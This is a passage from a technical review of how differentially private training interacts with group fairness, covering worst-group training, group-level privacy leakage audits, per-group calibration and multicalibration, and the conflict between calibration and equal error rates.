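Privacy widened the gap under ordinary training in all three cases. Hansen and colleagues report that under worst-group training, privacy narrowed the gap on four of the five datasets, all except earnings calls. The blogs result is weak evidence of narrowing, because the gap fell only from 0.078 to 0.077, far less than the variation between runs.

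Lower overall performance probably explains the improvement on the American reviews, where F1 under worst-group training fell from 0.899 to 0.342 at ε ≈ 1. Half the test reviews were positive and half negative, so a model that gave every review the same label would score 0.333 if F1 is averaged over the two classes. On the British reviews, F1 fell from 0.931 to 0.820, and the gap under ordinary non-private training was only 0.018, so there was little unfairness to correct.

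The face images were grouped by gender and hair colour, and the smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 of about 163,000 training images. In the non-private worst-group model, the worst group's accuracy was 51 percentage points below the best group's, so it was at most 49%. The private model had an overall accuracy of 87.3% and a gap of 5.6 points, so every group's accuracy was at least about 82%. The worst group's accuracy was therefore at least 33 points higher in the private model, while overall accuracy was 8 points lower. A general decline in accuracy cannot explain the smaller gap, because the worst group's accuracy rose.

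Hansen and colleagues attribute the improvement to DP acting as a regularizer. A large network can fit nearly every training example, including the blond men. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so worst-group training has nothing left to correct, even if the network still fails on new photographs of blond men. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues had earlier found that worst-group training helps only with strong regularization. Like other regularizers, DP-SGD prevents a close fit to individual examples, so the worst-off group keeps a high training loss that worst-group training can reduce.

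This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate it. The non-private models had little regularization, and worst-group training was already known to work badly under that condition. Non-private worst-group training with strong regularization might have narrowed the gap as much while losing less accuracy. The theoretical support is also weak, because Hansen and colleagues cite Christopher Bishop's 1995 proof that training with noise acts like a penalty on large weights, which concerns noise added to a network's inputs, not its gradients.

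Comparing the two private models is more useful for a developer who has to use DP. At ε ≈ 1, worst-group training reduced the gap on faces from 0.770 to 0.056 and lowered overall accuracy by 5.9 points. On blogs, it reduced the gap from 0.136 to 0.077 and lowered F1 by 0.018. It also reduced the gap on earnings calls from 0.573 to 0.421, although only 42 of the 375 training calls had a female chief executive.

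These are the most relevant results for pretrained models, but the batches were small (16 texts or 64 photographs), which usually hurts private training. The stated ε may also be too low. Worst-group training uses losses on the private data to choose which group to favour. That choice needs its own noise, as the counts in DPSGD-F do, but Hansen and colleagues don't describe any.

### Privacy risk for the smaller group

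A model that learns more from a small group's records may also reveal more about them. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Hongyan Chang and Reza Shokri in which training for fairness widened differences in privacy leakage between groups. DP caps the leakage for everyone, but leakage below the cap can still differ between groups.

Group-specific clipping thresholds give groups different privacy guarantees, as Xu and colleagues intend. Every group receives noise scaled to the largest threshold. With thresholds of 4.1 for the minority and 1.8 for the majority, the noise is 2.3 times as large relative to the most a majority example can contribute as it is relative to the most a minority example can. The minority still has the full (ε, δ) guarantee, and the majority has a stronger one.

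Yang and colleagues measured actual leakage by testing how well an attacker can tell whether a record was in the training data. They randomly split the records into two halves, trained one model on each half, and repeated this until they had 400 models, so each record was in the training data of exactly half the models. The attacker guesses that a record was included if the model's loss on it is below a threshold fitted to that record. A record's privacy risk is twice the attacker's accuracy on that record, minus one, which is zero for random guessing. A group's risk is the average over its members.

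On MNIST, with the digits as groups, the difference between the most and least exposed groups was 4.9 percentage points without DP and 3.5 points with DP-SGD at ε = 10. In older audits, which use one threshold for all records or for a whole group, the differences were smaller and DP appeared to widen them slightly.

The higher risks measured by the new audit are not necessarily more accurate, because the attacker can fit chance variation when every record has its own threshold. With 200 models on each side, a record that leaked nothing would still show a risk of about six points. This inflation should affect all groups similarly, so the differences between groups are more reliable than the absolute risks.

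The groups that most influenced the model's updates were also the most exposed. Yang and colleagues therefore propose DP-SGD-S, which lowers the clipping threshold for groups whose members contribute most to the gradient and raises it for the others, up to a limit. The method needs group labels and uses a small part of the privacy budget to estimate each group's contribution. Their results at ε = 10 follow, with risk differences in percentage points.

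| Dataset | Risk difference, non-private | Risk difference, DP-SGD | Risk difference, DP-SGD-S | Accuracy, DP-SGD | Accuracy, DP-SGD-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.92 | 3.54 | 2.92 | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| UTKFace (faces) | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 86.8% | 84.6% |
| Law | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 89.7% | 89.6% |
| Adult | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 84.9% | 84.9% |

DP-SGD-S narrowed the difference in risk between groups on every dataset, and in more than 90% of cases it did not raise the risk of the groups that were already better protected. On the two image datasets, it also lowered accuracy by about two points. Stricter privacy also narrows the risk difference, so DP-SGD with a smaller ε might have narrowed it as much on those datasets with the same loss of accuracy.

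DP-SGD-S tends to give a group with large gradients a lower clipping threshold to protect its privacy, while DPSGD-F tends to give it a higher one to protect its accuracy. Yang and colleagues report that DP-SGD-S did not worsen accuracy gaps but left existing ones in place. They did not audit DPSGD-F or worst-group training, so their results do not show how much privacy risk those methods add for a small group under DP.

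Yang and colleagues tested DP-SGD-S on logistic regression and small networks. It would need changes to work with full fine-tuning of a large pretrained model, because it estimates a group's contribution by adding noise to every coordinate of the group's summed gradient. With 100 million parameters and a noise multiplier of 10 for this step, the noise vector would have a length of about 100,000. The summed gradient's length is at most the number of the group's examples in the batch, so the noise would hide the contribution almost completely. Training an adapter with 393,000 parameters, as Matzken and colleagues did, would reduce the noise to a length of about 6,300, which is still longer than the summed gradient could be in a batch of 4,096.

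## Whether confidence is equally reliable for every group

A model's confidence can be less reliable for some groups than for others even after the accuracy gap between them narrows. In theory, gradient clipping should inflate confidence more for groups whose labels are harder to predict, and temperature scaling with a single temperature cannot correct groups that need different adjustments. No one appears to have published calibration errors by group for a privately fine-tuned model, so the size of the problem is unknown.

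### Calibration within a group

A model is calibrated within a group if its confidence matches its accuracy among that group's members. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, study models that output a probability f of a positive label. They define the calibration gap for group a as

cal(a) = E[ |f − Pr(Y = 1 | f, A = a)| given A = a ],

where Y is the true label and A is the person's group. This resembles ECE for one group, without bins.

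A model that is calibrated within every group is also calibrated overall. The reverse is not true, because underconfidence in one group can cancel overconfidence in another, as with the news articles and medical notes discussed earlier.

Ordinary training often produces calibration within groups without trying to. Liu and colleagues prove that

cal(a) ≤ 2 √( (L(f) − L*) / (κ · Pr[A = a]) ).

L(f) is the model's expected loss, L* is the lowest loss possible for a predictor that knows the features and the group, and κ is a constant, equal to 1 for squared error. If the model's squared error is 0.001 above the minimum, the gap is at most 0.09 for a group with half the data and at most 0.28 for a group with 5%. In the paper's experiments on the Adult income data and on data about criminal defendants in Florida, ordinary models came fairly close to calibration for many groups, even when group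 membership was not an input.

Differential privacy weakens this guarantee because clipping moves the model away from the lowest loss. Missing information can also cause miscalibration, even without differential privacy. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) finds that when people with the same features have different outcomes in different groups, models that ignore group membership are miscalibrated for subgroups. Adding group membership as an input restored calibration.

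### Two groups and one temperature

The one-weight model of clipping can show how privacy might affect two groups differently. Suppose groups A and B are equally large and each has its own weight. In group A, 80% of labels are positive, and in group B 60% are, perhaps because doctors disagree more often about group B's X-rays. The model predicts the positive class for everyone, so its accuracy is 80% in group A and 60% in group B. With a clipping threshold of C = 0.1, its confidence is as follows.

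| Group | Accuracy | Confidence | Temperature needed | Confidence at T = 4 | Confidence after subtracting 2.3 from the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 97.5% | 2.6 | 71% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 93.3% | 6.5 | 66% | 58% |

Before correction, the model is overconfident by 18 percentage points in group A and 33 in group B. Using a temperature of 4 for both groups brings average confidence to 69%, close to the overall accuracy of 70%. But the model is then underconfident by 9 points in group A and still overconfident by 6 in group B. The temperature with the lowest log loss, about 3.5, leaves errors of similar size in the same directions.

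ECE computed with narrow bins would detect these errors, because the two groups fall into different bins. But in real data, members of both groups usually share bins, where their errors can cancel.

The last column shows that subtracting a constant from every score, which Platt scaling can do with its offset, nearly calibrates both groups without using group membership. This works only because the model's confidence differs between the groups. If predictions with 90% confidence were right 85% of the time in one group and 70% in the other, no correction based on confidence alone could calibrate both.

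### What the experiments leave out

Existing studies cannot show whether this happens in real models. Zhang and colleagues report only overall ECE. Berrada and colleagues compare groups of patients by AUC, which cannot detect whether a model is overconfident about one group.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues came closest to reporting calibration by group in their 2026 study of chest X-rays. They calculated ECE for each sex and age band but published only the AUC for these groups. Overall ECE fell under strict privacy for all four pretrained starting points, including the one described earlier.

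These averages could hide large differences between age bands, because the extra weight on rare findings may inflate predictions more in some bands than in others. For an enlarged heart in PadChest, a Spanish X-ray dataset, the weight is about 10, which pushes the model towards odds ten times too high. The finding appears in 1% of test images of patients under 40 and 18% of test images of patients aged 70 or over. A model that knew only a patient's age band would predict about 9% and 69% for these groups, which is 8 and 51 percentage points too high. Private training seems to have reduced such errors overall, but perhaps not equally for every age band.

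Even if ECE were published for each group, the figures would need careful interpretation, because chance inflates ECE in small samples. One of the five test sets has only 69 X-rays of patients aged 70 or over. A perfectly calibrated model whose predictions were spread evenly across the study's 15 bins would have an ECE of about 0.15 on those 69 images. On the 18,383 X-rays from the same age band in the German hospital's test set, it would have an ECE of about 0.01. A fair comparison would use samples of the same size from each group.

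### Fitting a correction for each group

The simplest remedy is to fit a separate temperature for each group. If the groups do not overlap, adding one person changes only one group's held-out data, so each fit can use the full ε. The proof by Zhang and colleagues does not strictly cover a split by group, but a similar argument applies. If the groups overlap, as women and older patients do, one person can affect several fits, and the privacy losses add up.

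Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). It requires a model to be approximately calibrated in every group on a list chosen in advance, all at once. The groups can overlap and can include combinations such as older women. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* uses a version that works roughly this way.

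1. Divide each group's predictions into intervals, such as 70% to 80%.
2. In each interval that contains at least 0.1% of the sample, compare the average prediction with the share of positive outcomes.
3. Where the two differ by more than one percentage point, adjust those predictions.
4. Repeat until every remaining difference is within one point, since an adjustment for women can upset the calibration of older patients.

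Shifting an interval's predictions by the observed difference lowers the squared error on that sample, so the process must eventually stop. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) describes a weaker condition, multiaccuracy, which requires only that the average prediction in each group match the average outcome. Multiaccuracy needs much less data because it does not divide groups into intervals.

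Both a temperature per group and this form of multicalibration require knowing each new person's group. *A Unifying Perspective on Multi-Calibration* (2023) notes that varying predictions by group is impractical in many settings, for example when the groups are protected demographics. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) studies guessing group membership from other data when labels are missing. On CheXpert, the guessed sex was wrong for 2.7% of patients. Because of such errors, calibration for the guessed groups carries over only partly to the real ones.

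A developer can also use prediction sets and choose a separate threshold for each group, so that the sets contain the right label at least 90% of the time in every group. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* warns that this makes the sets larger on average. People also make more accurate decisions with smaller sets, so a group that needs large sets benefits less from the model, even though its sets contain the right label as often as other groups' sets do.

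### Why small groups are harder to correct

Correcting a model's confidence for a group requires estimating how often the model is right about that group. Even without privacy, this estimate is uncertain when the sample is small. *A Simple and Practical Method for Reducing the Disparate Impact* (2023), which studies private estimates of group averages, emphasises that privacy noise always adds to this sampling error.

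The privacy noise also grows faster than the sampling error as groups shrink. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a developer counts its correct answers in a group of known size n. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most one, so the standard Laplace noise for ε = 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Dividing the count by n to get the accuracy reduces this to 1.4/n, while the sampling error is 0.4/√n. The table gives both in percentage points.

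| People in the group | Sampling error | Privacy noise, one group | Privacy noise, ten overlapping groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 28 |

The last column assumes that each person could belong to all ten groups, so each count can use only a tenth of ε. Better accounting would reduce this noise somewhat. Privacy adds little to the error when the developer corrects one group of a few hundred people, but the noise can be too large for a method that checks many overlapping groups to work. Multicalibration also divides each group into intervals. With 10,000 held-out people, the 0.1% minimum in the emergency admissions study would allow intervals of only ten people, far too few to meet a tolerance of one percentage point, even without privacy noise.

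A temperature is easier to fit because it is a single number. In the earlier example with batches of 2,000, noise moved a shared temperature by only about 0.0005 per step. A group with 2% of the data supplies only 40 examples per batch, so noise moves its temperature 50 times as much, by 0.025 per step, or about 0.25 over 100 steps. A change of 0.25 is still tolerable for a temperature of 2.6 or 6.5.

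In experiments across many devices, Maddock and colleagues also found that methods that adjust the scores with a few parameters generally outperformed those that estimate accuracy bin by bin, which need more clipping and noise. They measured calibration by class, not by group of people, but multicalibration would probably have the same problem because it also works interval by interval.

Private prediction sets become impractical sooner. In the earlier example of 90% coverage at ε = 1, 200 held-out people were too few to set a useful threshold, so a group of that size could not have its own. A developer could combine small groups, but would lose the separate guarantee for each.

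### The conflict with equal error rates

Calibration within groups can conflict with other kinds of fairness. Suppose a model gives each patient in two groups of 100 either an 80% or a 20% chance of having a disease, and these probabilities are correct in both groups. In the first group, 50 patients receive the higher probability and 50 the lower, so 50 are ill (40 + 10). In the second, 20 receive the higher and 80 the lower, so 32 are ill (16 + 16).

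If doctors treat everyone whose predicted probability of disease is above 50%, they treat 80% of the ill patients in the group with more disease but only 50% of those in the other group. They also treat 20% of the healthy patients in the first group and 6% in the second. The equalized odds difference is the larger of these two gaps, so it is 30 percentage points even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

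Doctors could treat 80% of the ill patients in both groups by also treating 48 of the 80 low-probability patients in the group with less disease. But they would then treat 62% of that group's healthy patients, up from 6%, compared with 20% in the other group.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and Alexandra Chouldechova independently showed that this conflict is general. As Liu and colleagues summarise the result, exact calibration within groups is incompatible with equal true and false positive rates, except in very restrictive cases such as perfect prediction or equal base rates (the same share of positive labels in each group). Geoff Pleiss and colleagues later showed that a calibrated model can have one error rate equal across groups, but only by making some predictions less informative.

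The conflict between calibration and equal error rates was at the centre of a dispute over Compas, a score that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that the score had different false positive rates for Black and white defendants. The company behind it replied that the score was calibrated for each racial group. Both statements can be true when reoffending rates differ between groups.

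Attempts to equalise groups can damage calibration. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), which examines models trained without DP, found that fairer models tended to have larger differences in ECE between groups. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested a method that makes a model's internal representations similar for two groups with different base rates. Confidence became too high in the group with the lower base rate and too low in the other. The study measures this with a slope, the number by which the scores must be multiplied, before adding an offset, to calibrate them. On Adult, the slope for the group with the lower base rate fell from 0.96 to 0.06, equivalent to a temperature of about 17.

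Private training can make error rates more equal across groups only because the model has learned less. Liu and colleagues prove that, when base rates differ between groups, a model close to the lowest possible loss must have a gap between groups on a measure related to equalized odds. The private classifiers of toxic comments had learned less and had a smaller gap.

The better target depends on how people use the model. A doctor who weighs the stated probability against other evidence needs calibration within groups, so that 80% means the same thing for every patient. If a hospital uses a fixed threshold to decide automatically who gets a follow-up scan, unequal rates of missed disease may matter more. Calibration still helps if the aim is to make positive decisions equally reliable across groups. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) proposes a method for this and proves that the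 resulting predictive parity difference is at most twice the largest calibration error within the groups.

Calibration within groups is not enough, because a model can achieve it by giving every member of a group the group's base rate as a probability. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found something similar in their X-ray study. At ε ≤ 1, the model that started from random parameters had the lowest ECE of the five models, 5.8%, although it did little better than guessing. They therefore recommend reporting a measure of ranking alongside calibration.
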